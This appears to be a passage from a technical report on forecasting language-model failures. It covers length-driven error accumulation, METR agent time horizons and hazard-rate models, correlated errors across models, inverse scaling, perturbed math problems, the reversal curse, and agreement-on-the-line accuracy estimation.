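In 2025, researchers publicly disputed whether such a drop reflects many small slips or a failure to reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on steadily larger versions of four kinds of puzzle. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had room for longer ones.

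One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A puzzle with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer. If a model makes each move correctly with probability 0.999, it will solve 88% of puzzles with 7 disks, 36% with 10 and 2% with 12. A plot of the share solved against the number of disks looks like a collapse, even though the error rate per move never changes.

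Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), raised other problems. Some complete answers were too long for the models' output limits. Some river-crossing puzzles had no solution, yet the scoring counted the models' answers as failures. When Lawsen asked models to write a program that would print the Hanoi moves, rather than list the moves themselves, they did well on a large puzzle.

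To test the same question, Raju and Netrapalli asked models for only the first c moves of a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They relabelled the disks at random so that models couldn't copy a memorized solution, and supplied a rule for finding each move. Accuracy still fell sharply as c increased, and it followed their curve. They conclude that the cause is an accumulation of small errors and not a failure of reasoning. Because the models were given the rule, they didn't fail for lack of a method, but they may have stopped applying it consistently.

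Length can't explain all of the Apple results. One model solved Hanoi puzzles that take 31 moves but failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger river-crossing puzzles are rare on the web, which would make the failure an effect of task frequency.

Lawsen's request for a program may be the most useful part of the dispute for prediction. The puzzle results might predict how often a model makes mistakes when it has to write out a thousand moves, but they are little help in predicting the failures of an agent that can run code.

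### Predicting which procedures extend to longer inputs

Researchers have also tried to predict from theory, before any test, which tasks a transformer can learn from short examples and then perform on longer ones. In 2021, Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can compute. In *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?* (2024), Zhou, Bradley and colleagues restricted RASP to operations that should be easy for a transformer to learn, and called the result RASP-L.

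"What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization" conjectures that a transformer will tend to extend a task to longer inputs if the task can be solved at every length by a short program in RASP-L, a programming language modeled on the transformer's operations. Copying a sequence in which no symbol repeats has such a program, which finds the current symbol in the original and writes the one that follows it. This method fails when symbols repeat, because the same symbol may be followed by different ones. As the conjecture predicts, small transformers trained from scratch could copy longer sequences than they were trained on only when no symbol repeated.

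The theory can also predict how a change in format affects performance. Ordinary addition is difficult partly because the model has to write the leading digit first, and that digit may depend on a carry that starts at the last digit. Writing the digits in reverse order and marking their positions makes a short program possible, and Zhou, Bradley and colleagues found that these changes helped.

Their conjecture was informal, but *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of it for an idealized learning process. The paper used a related language, C-RASP, to show which tasks the result covers, and small trained transformers again largely matched the predictions.

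Like McCoy and colleagues' derivation from next-word prediction, these theories predict the direction of an effect before it is tested. But their experiments mostly use small networks that learn a single task. A commercial model has seen many versions of addition and can write out intermediate steps, so it's unclear which program to attribute to it. The theories also don't predict an error rate. Raju and Netrapalli's tasks all have a simple repeating solution, yet the models still failed once the problems were long enough.

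### Long inputs and long chains of steps

A task can have a long input or require many steps, and error rates on one kind of length don't necessarily predict errors on the other. If the law firm asks a model to find the termination date in a 300-page contract, the input is long but the task takes few steps. Calculating interest on a loan over 200 periods takes hundreds of steps, even though the request may be one sentence.

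In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du and colleagues isolated the effect of input length by adding irrelevant material to fixed questions in mathematics, coding and other areas. Accuracy fell substantially as the input grew, even when the models could repeat all the relevant information exactly and the added material was mostly blank space. A test of whether a model can find a fact in a long document would therefore overestimate how well it can use that fact.

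In long tasks, a model's earlier mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2026), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models everything they needed to carry out a long series of simple operations, and varied how many errors appeared in the record of earlier steps. At the same length, models made more mistakes when the record contained more errors. This violates the assumption that errors at different steps are independent. Models that reasoned before each answer largely avoided the effect, so it may not carry over from older systems to newer ones.

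### Time horizons for agents

An *agent* is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, that works through a task on its own. Agents choose their own steps, so there is no obvious number of steps, n, to put into a formula. METR, a research non-profit, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times people on a set of mostly software-related tasks, runs each agent several times on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success rate against the logarithm of human time. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. As METR (2026) has stressed, the horizon is not how long an agent can work alone, because agents often finish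 much faster than a person would.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the declining curve. He suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. This is called a constant *hazard rate*, and it carries the idea of independent steps over to continuous time. If the hazard rate is λ, success on a task of length t has probability

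S(t) = exp(−λt)

To find the 50% horizon, we set S equal to 0.5 and get T₅₀ = −ln(0.5) / λ. Likewise, T₈₀ = −ln(0.8) / λ. The unknown λ cancels when we divide:

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

An agent's 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of its 50% horizon, however capable the agent is. This makes the proposal easy to test on new models.

In METR's early results, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times. The gap was wider for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. METR estimated its 50% horizon on the original task suite at 4 hours 49 minutes, so a constant hazard would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Even the lower end of METR's confidence interval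 for the 50% horizon, 1 hour 49 minutes, would imply an 80% horizon of 35 minutes, although the 27-minute estimate is uncertain too.

The result for a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, is less clear. METR put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours". With a constant hazard, that implies an 80% horizon of more than 5 hours, but the estimate was 3 hours 6 minutes. However, the interval for the 50% horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and the low end would imply an 80% horizon of 2.7 hours, so a constant hazard could still fit this model.

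### Does the risk fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times. The curve adds a parameter k that lets the hazard change over time. The hazard is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people, it was about 0.37.

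This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to withdraw the constant hazard assumption in February 2026. Under a Weibull curve, the 80% horizon equals the 50% horizon multiplied by 0.322 to the power 1/k. With k = 0.6, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon should be about 44 minutes, which is closer to METR's 27 than the original 93. Opus 4.5 still puzzled Ord. He had expected the large gap between its two horizons to give it an unusually low k, but its k was similar to that of other agents.

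The choice of curve matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fitted about equally well, each doing better for seven language models. But according to Ord, the 99% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time) is only about a twentieth as long under the Weibull curve as under the logistic. The data don't show which curve is right, so a forecast of that horizon could be off by a factor of 20.

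The conclusion that hazards fall also has a deeper problem, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern even when the hazard is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the other half. Averaged over both groups, success reaches 80% at about 7 minutes and 50% at about 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.15 instead of the 0.32 expected from a single constant hazard. As length increases, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so its remaining successes come from the easy ones and the overall curve flattens.

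Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that this ambiguity is general. If a logistic horizon curve's 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon, a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can produce exactly the same curve as a mixture of tasks with rising hazards. The low ratio for Opus 4.5 is therefore evidence against a single constant hazard for all tasks, but not against a constant hazard within each task.

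Repeated runs of the same task can test whether the hazard is constant within a task. If it is, two successful runs of a 30-minute task are as probable as one successful run of an equally difficult 60-minute task, because both require the agent to survive 60 minutes. The curve for two successes should therefore match the single-run curve at twice the length, even if some tasks are much harder than others. This factor should be less than two if the hazard rises within a task and more than two if it falls. Requiring four successes should likewise shorten the 50% horizon by a factor of four under a constant hazard. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría (2026) that found an average factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4.

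Zhao's analysis found no good evidence of a falling hazard for any model. The results pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the most capable models in METR's first data release. Results from the second release were less consistent. When Zhao excluded tasks whose human times were estimated by experts rather than measured, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise. These findings depend on assumptions that METR's data can't verify, for example that hidden difficulty has the same distribution at every task length.

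Even a clearly rising hazard would have two possible explanations. Early mistakes could make later ones more likely, or tasks could become difficult for an agent faster than they become time-consuming for a person. Researchers would have to run agents on shorter and longer versions of the same task to distinguish between these explanations.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

Horizons help predict failures on new tasks only if the time a task takes humans reflects how difficult it is for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty from the models' results and compare it with human time. Human time was a good guide to difficulty over the whole range, but difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model whose horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes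 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Accounting for this flat stretch improved predictions on groups of related tasks that Nguyen and Fithian had left out when fitting their models. Their two models beat a straight-line version of METR's method on all 12 accuracy measures, and most of the improvement came from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

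Much of the variation in success between tasks is unrelated to their length. In 83% of cases, an agent's repeated runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. Nguyen and Fithian would have expected about 60% if length determined the chance of success and the runs were independent. A few trial runs may therefore be a better guide than length to whether an agent will complete a particular task.

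METR has examined one possible source of this variation, which it calls *messiness*. A messy task may lack clear feedback or require the agent to find information it wasn't given. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on messier tasks than length alone would predict. Each extra point on a 16-point messiness scale was associated with a success rate roughly 8 percentage points lower. Success rates improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks, so messiness seems to have lowered performance without changing the trend. But the suite contains few very messy tasks, so this is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

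In a March research note, METR (2026) judged the selection of tasks a more important source of uncertainty than the choice of statistical method, because adding or removing tasks can change the estimated horizons considerably. Only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so the kinds of task that happen to be common at a given length have a large influence on the estimates.

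Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a poor predictor of whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that human time correlated only weakly with success on questions about videos, and a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant work. A horizon measured on programming tasks therefore gives the law firm little basis for predicting how an agent will handle a two-hour contract review. Extrapolating to longer software projects is also uncertain, because METR's suite has no task longer than 30 hours. Difficulty levels off between 2 and 30 minutes, and its rate of increase could change again beyond 30 hours.

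## Do the errors of one model predict those of another?

When a vendor replaces one model with another, the task and inputs can stay the same. The old model's known errors then help predict failures only to the extent that the new model shares them. A competitor's model from the same year was probably trained on similar text by similar methods, so its errors may be similar too. A successor released two years later may have been trained in a way that didn't exist before, so its errors may differ more.

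### Choosing the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the errors of contemporary models on three datasets. Two contained multiple-choice results from public leaderboards. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, ran one with 349 models and 12,032 questions. Stanford University ran the other, called HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well the résumé fitted the job description in each of 1,800 pairs.

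On the HELM leaderboard, the average pair of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions both got wrong. Each question has three wrong options, so models guessing at random among them would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Some wrong options attract more errors than others, which raises agreement even between unrelated models. Suppose one of three wrong options attracts 70% of errors and the other two attract 15% each. When two unrelated models both get a question wrong, they would choose the same option 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² ≈ 54% of the time. Some of the measured agreement may therefore come from the questions. This hardly matters for forecasting, because if most current models choose a particular wrong option, another model of the same generation will probably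 choose it too.

Models from the same company agreed more often on both leaderboards, but on HELM accuracy mattered more. In Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong. Coming from the same company adds about 2 percentage points. If both models are instead one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement rises to about 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same difference in accuracy adds about 5 points, while sharing a company and sharing a base architecture each add about 7.

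The accuracy effect may arise because the questions that strong models still miss have an especially tempting wrong option, and not because the models reason alike. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for such differences between questions.

They report that the measured features explain between 34% and 62% of the variation in agreement, depending on the dataset. Some of the remaining variation is hard to anticipate. For example, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed.

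### Failing on the same questions

If two models often give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, one model's error helps predict which wrong answer the other will give if it fails too. To estimate the chance that the other model will fail, one has to know instead how much the sets of questions the two models miss overlap.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access on 305 multiple-choice questions. All the models answered the same 95 questions correctly and missed the same 5. On the other 205, some models were right and others wrong, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that most failures are specific to particular models.

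The models' errors overlap more than that reading suggests. Their accuracies ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. If their errors were independent, the chance that all 15 models would answer a given question correctly would be the product of their accuracies, or about 1%. At that rate, all 15 would be right on about three questions, but they were all right on 95. So if one of these models gets a question right, the others are much more likely to get it right too, and their failures are concentrated on the remaining questions.

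Some errors common to every model are faults in the test, even though common errors look like the safest ones to predict. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) examined 37 models' answers to the more than 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro. There were 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, and the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer varied widely among these questions.

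On one question, all 37 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, and on six more, 36 of them did. In six of these seven cases, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such cases exceptional and believes most of the official answers are right. Still, when nearly all models choose the same answer and are marked wrong, there is good reason to check the answer key before recording a weakness of the models.

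The hardest Colombian questions had similar problems. Two were about a government resolution that the testers hadn't supplied. One concerned a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The next model will probably also fail the questions about the resolution on the same test, but probably not when a law firm attaches the document.

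### Why a second opinion adds less than expected

Shared errors also limit the gain from asking several models. A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right on about 98%.

For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but majority voting doesn't show which model that is. The vote still did better than 11 of the 15 models, so it helps someone who doesn't know which model is best, although Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help.

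They also report that when models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' 60%. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, chance alone would make it fairly high. When two models pick wrong options at random on a four-option question, that share is 100% in a third of cases and 50% in the rest, which averages to 67%.

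The same problem affects tests in which one model grades another. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the grading model would get 80 right. Both are wrong on 15, and on 9 of these they give the same wrong answer. If the grader accepts only answers that match its own, it accepts those 9 wrong answers and rejects the 5 correct answers on questions that only it gets wrong, so the measured accuracy is 74% instead of 70%. Kim and colleagues found this pattern in real data, with graders overestimating the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. An error rate measured this way could already be too low before anyone applies it to a new setting.

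### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Errors shared by models from the same period are weak evidence of how errors will change as models improve. The retest of o1-preview showed that an error pattern can persist in a new model even when the error rates change a great deal. Other published failures have changed in different ways.

*Inverse scaling* means that performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or train on more data. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) describe a public contest to find such tasks. They received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11. They tested the tasks on several series of models, including some that the contestants couldn't use, to check that the pattern wasn't limited to one company's models. Most of the winning tasks showed inverse scaling in the majority of the series.

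Judged by agreement among models of the same period, this was strong evidence. But before that paper came out, Wei, Kim and colleagues had already tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022). The largest PaLM used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. The reversal was often only partial, and on several tasks the largest PaLM did no better than the smallest.

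Both papers suggest that an easier task hidden inside the real one could cause this decline. One contest question asks what a beagle is *not* a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. A small model can't handle the format and answers at random. A larger one can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the "not", so it does worse than chance. A still larger one accounts for the "not". If this explanation is right, the decline ends once models are large enough to solve the task, but the declining part of the curve doesn't show how large that is.

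Early results for GPT-4 show how hard it was to extrapolate from earlier models, because the trend reversed on one task and continued on another. The first task tested a simple logical inference: if John has a pet, then he has a dog, and he doesn't have a dog, so he has no pet. In most model series, small models accepted this inference nearly every time and large ones almost never did, but GPT-4 was nearly perfect. The second task, Memo Trap, asked for a variation on a familiar phrase, such as a quote that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy". Accuracy had also fallen with size on this task, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model.

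Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) appear to have run the most recent retest, in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. They gave nine of the tasks to three reasoning models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. All three scored above 98% on the logic task, however long they reasoned. On most of the other tasks, longer reasoning helped or made little difference. Memo Trap was again an exception, at least for Claude Sonnet 4, which did worse with extended reasoning than without it. They varied the length of reasoning but not model size, so they didn't test whether larger versions of these models would do worse.

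They also designed new tasks on which longer reasoning harms accuracy. In one, the prompt mentions two items, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statistics or program code, and asks how many items there are. The answer is always two. With irrelevant statistics, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. With irrelevant code, its accuracy fell to about 80% when the prompt asked for more reasoning, but the accuracy of o3, a model from the same period, rose under the same conditions.

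### Mathematics problems with new numbers or extra clauses

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 models on new versions of 100 problems from GSM8K, a popular set of school-level word problems. Each problem had 50 versions with different names and numbers. The paper reported that accuracy dropped on the new versions, and that changing numbers lowered it more than changing names. For some models, including GPT-4o, the drop was negligible.

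Mirzadeh and colleagues gave models math word problems with an added clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer. For example, a problem about counting fruit might mention that a few pieces are unusually small. This lowered accuracy by up to 65%. They hypothesized that models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. If so, any model trained the same way should fail similarly.

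The evidence on changed numbers has since weakened. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the experiment on 20 of the original models, all open and fairly small. Their analysis, which took into account that 50 versions of one problem are not 50 independent problems, found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only 8 of the 20 models. The new versions also contained larger numbers on average, which makes the arithmetic harder. When they controlled for this, the effect was no longer significant for four of the eight.

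A small real drop could easily fail to reach significance, because the original set has only 100 problems. For a model that gets 80% of them right, the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

Długosz and colleagues also found signs that similar drops had different causes. For Microsoft's phi-2, the drop disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the arithmetic, which suggests trouble with calculation. For Google's gemma-2b, the drop remained after a simple change of wording but disappeared when the prompt also had the model list the known quantities first, which suggests the model was losing track of which number belonged to what. Two models can therefore show the same error pattern but respond differently to the same change in their environment. The researchers say these explanations are guesses from behaviour, and they didn't examine the models' internals.

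Another problem is that some of the supposedly irrelevant clauses may be relevant. If a problem mentions that five of the apples are rotten, a careful reader might not count them. A rerun in March 2026 tested this with newly written clauses, because Apple had not released its own. GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did much worse when the set included ambiguous clauses. With only clearly irrelevant clauses, their scores fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

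Better training can't explain all of this, because GPT-4o was also in the 2024 experiment, where a single clause cut its accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. For that model, the drop almost disappeared because the clauses were different. But the new clauses may have been easier than Apple's, and only 117 of 945 passed the stricter check for relevance. The rerun therefore supports a narrower prediction for the law firm, that a current model may well act on a remark in a contract when its relevance is unclear but will probably ignore one that is plainly irrelevant.

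### The reversal curse

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the *reversal curse*, a failure to use a learned fact in the opposite direction. They trained versions of GPT-3 and Llama on invented facts of the form "A is B", such as a person's name followed by a description. The models could then give the description when asked about the name, but when asked who fitted the description, they did no better than if they had never seen the fact.

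They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. Models can easily reverse a fact that is in the prompt, but have trouble when they must recall it from training.

Next-word prediction may explain this. A sentence that begins with "Tom Cruise" and ends with "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" trains a model to produce her name after his, but doesn't directly train it to produce his name after hers, and few texts mention her first.

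Output probability gives the wrong forecast here. "Tom Cruise" is a far more common piece of text than "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", so the question with his name as the answer should be easier. Input probability gives the right forecast, because the harder question contains the rare name. Both factors come from the same derivation by McCoy and colleagues, and someone who knew only that both had an effect couldn't have said which would have the stronger effect in this case.

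The explanation depends on the order in which models read text, so changing that order might remove the failure. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on text in both its ordinary and reverse order, and the models became much better at reversed questions. In 2025, Nie and colleagues introduced LLaDA, a language model that learns to fill in words hidden at random positions instead of always predicting the next one. They asked models for the next or previous line of well-known Chinese poems. GPT-4o got 83% of the next lines right and 34% of the previous ones. LLaDA got about half of the next lines right, but more than 40% of the previous ones.

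The size of the gap in the leading models of 2026 is less clear. A reasoning model can list possible sons and check each one in the easier direction, and a model with a search tool can look up the name. Neither method requires the model to have stored the fact in both directions.

Testing more models in 2023 would have made the reversal curse look more permanent, since nearly all of them learned by predicting the next word. The agreement among the tested models was good evidence that another model of the same kind would have the problem, but it couldn't be used to predict how LLaDA would do, because LLaDA learned differently from all of them.

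## Does accuracy on one dataset predict accuracy on another?

Testing many models on the same questions shows how much their errors overlap. Researchers can also test those models on a second dataset to see how much accuracy each one loses and whether the losses follow a rule. A reliable rule would let the law firm forecast a model's accuracy on a new client's contracts from its accuracy on earlier contracts, even without knowing what caused the errors.

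### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such a rule with more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They trained the models on data from one source, tested each on fresh data from that source and on data from a different one, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. For many distribution shifts, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line after a *probit* transformation of both accuracies:

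Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new setting) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the old setting) + b

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 90% to 95% counts as about the same improvement as going from 50% to 64%. With a slope *a* of 1 and an intercept *b* of −0.5, the formula gives:

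| Old accuracy | Φ⁻¹ of old accuracy | After subtracting 0.5 | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.78 | 78% |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.14 | 87% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.83 | 97% |

The model that scores 90% on one dataset loses 12 points on the other, and the one that scores 95% loses only 8. Assuming the second model would also lose 12 points would underestimate its accuracy on the other dataset by 4 points.

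The fit was often very close. Miller and colleagues tested 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, and on a second set collected in nearly the same way. The line explained 99.5% of the variation in accuracy. It explained 98.4% for satellite images from later years, with each model scored on the region of the world where it did worst. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. Older methods such as nearest neighbours, which classify an image by finding similar ones, followed the same line as neural networks.

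For other shifts, no single line related accuracy on the two datasets. In one dataset, models must decide whether a patch of tissue contains a tumour, and the new images come from a hospital that contributed no training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation. In a wildlife dataset, models first trained on a large general image collection followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so predicting a new model's accuracy would require knowing which line it follows.

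Fitting the line also requires labelled answers from the new setting, to measure several models' accuracy there. The law firm would have to check several models' answers on the new client's contracts before it could use the formula. After that, it could predict other models' accuracy on those contracts from their scores in the old setting alone, which might be worthwhile if the vendor releases updates often.

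### Fitting the line without labels

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to estimate the line from unlabelled data. They measured *agreement*, the share of items on which two models give the same answer. Whenever accuracy followed a line, agreement between neural networks did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. When accuracy followed no clear line, neither did agreement. The method is as follows:

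1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled data from the old setting.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the old data and on unlabelled data from the new setting.
3. Apply the probit transformation and plot new agreement against old agreement, with one point per pair. If the points don't lie close to a line, don't trust the forecast.
4. Fit a line to the points to get *a* and *b*.
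5. Put each model's old accuracy into the formula.

Suppose the law firm has three models. The three pairs agree on 85%, 90% and 95% of the old contracts, and on 70%, 78% and 87% of the new ones. The line through these points has a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.5. A model that was right on 92% of the old contracts should then be right on about 82% of the new ones, and the firm hasn't checked a single new answer. (Three points are too few to show convincingly that there is a line. The original study used dozens or hundreds of models.)

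A second version of the method also uses how often each particular model agrees with the others in the new setting. Let A₁ and A₂ be the old accuracies of two models and G their old agreement, and mark the values in the new setting with a prime. If accuracy and agreement share a line, then

½ [Φ⁻¹(A₁′) + Φ⁻¹(A₂′)] = Φ⁻¹(G′) + a × (½ [Φ⁻¹(A₁) + Φ⁻¹(A₂)] − Φ⁻¹(G))

Every term on the right side of the equation is known or estimated without new labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three models give three equations for three unknown accuracies. With more than three models, there are more equations than unknowns, and the method finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

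On seven of the eight image datasets with a clear line, this version's estimates were off by 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on average. On the eighth, CIFAR-10.2, the average error was 3.9 points because the agreement line is a little too high, as the published slopes show. For a model with 95% accuracy on the old dataset, the agreement line predicts 88% on the new one, while the accuracy line gives 84%. The agreement points lay almost exactly on a straight line, so the check in step 3 would not have revealed the problem. On two datasets without a clear line, including the tumour images, the average error was about 5 points.

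Baek and colleagues don't fully explain why the two lines should match, and the lines usually don't match for other kinds of classifier. The method can fail because two models also agree when they make the same mistake. If a shift causes both to make the same new errors, accuracy drops but agreement stays high, and the forecast is too optimistic. This is a serious concern for language models, because Kim and colleagues found that these models often choose the same wrong answer.

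### What happens with language models

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tested this concern on models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2. The researchers fine-tuned the models, which means they trained them further on a task. One task was to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage, and the researchers then tested the models on passages from other sources, such as Amazon reviews and Reddit.

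Copies of one model that differed only in the order or selection of their fine-tuning data agreed too often after the shift, and the method overestimated their accuracy. Starting each copy with a different random *head*, the final layer that turns a model's internal values into an answer, made their errors different enough. On the Reddit passages, the method's average error relative to the true score was 3.5% with random heads, 9.6% with reordered data and 13.9% with different subsets of the data.

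Combining different base models also worked. After fine-tuning, all the language models tested lay on the same accuracy line, perhaps because their original training texts were similar. The estimates for the Reddit passages were again off by about 4%, compared with 9% for the best of three methods based on the models' confidence. But on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another, using the agreement rate as the accuracy estimate did about as well.

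These results may not apply to the way most people use language models now. The method was unreliable for pretrained models used without fine-tuning, and *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* leaves long written answers to future work. A firm that sends prompts to several commercial chatbots is closer to these cases than to the ones where the method worked. To use the method, it would also need a rule for deciding when two differently worded answers agree.

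Newer language models provide some evidence for accuracy on the line. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) compares accuracy in a source language with accuracy in other languages, for small and frontier models. On three test sets, accuracy in each target language followed a linear trend with accuracy in the source language. This is encouraging for predicting accuracy across languages, but it is little evidence that accuracy on one task predicts accuracy on another.

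### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even if a line relating accuracy on two datasets fits well across models of widely varying accuracy, it may not help much in choosing between models with almost the same score. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, 100 times on the same data. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the final layer.

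The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another. On new examples from MNLI, the original benchmark, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a diagnostic set designed to catch models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. This works for many ordinary sentences, but "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On examples with subject and object swapped in this way, the models' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

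The models were reasonably consistent on five of HANS's six main categories. On the sixth, which contained the sentences where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. A likely reason is that MNLI contains too few such sentences for its score to depend much on whether a model uses the shortcut. Random details of training then determined how much each model relied on it. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) examines internal differences between the models that used the shortcut and those that didn't. The models' ordinary test scores did not reveal these differences.

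BERT is much smaller than current models, and few users now fine-tune a model in this way. But a developer can't afford to train a frontier model 100 times, so it's hard to know how much of its behaviour in unusual cases is due to chance.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that the problem is more general. Two models can both reach the lowest possible loss (a measure of how badly they predict text) on test data and still respond differently to prompts that never occur in that data, because those responses don't affect the loss.

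Language models with the same test loss can behave differently on prompts unlike their training data. In one experiment, researchers trained a small transformer on strings such as "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". These strings have equally many a's and b's, and no "a" comes after a "b". The prompt "abaa" breaks the second rule, so it can't occur in the training data, but a model could still obey the first rule by adding "bb". The model obeyed the first rule for 43.7% of such prompts. The researchers then trained two more models, one with extra data that encouraged following the first rule and one with extra data that discouraged it. All three models had the same test loss, but they followed the first rule at very different rates.

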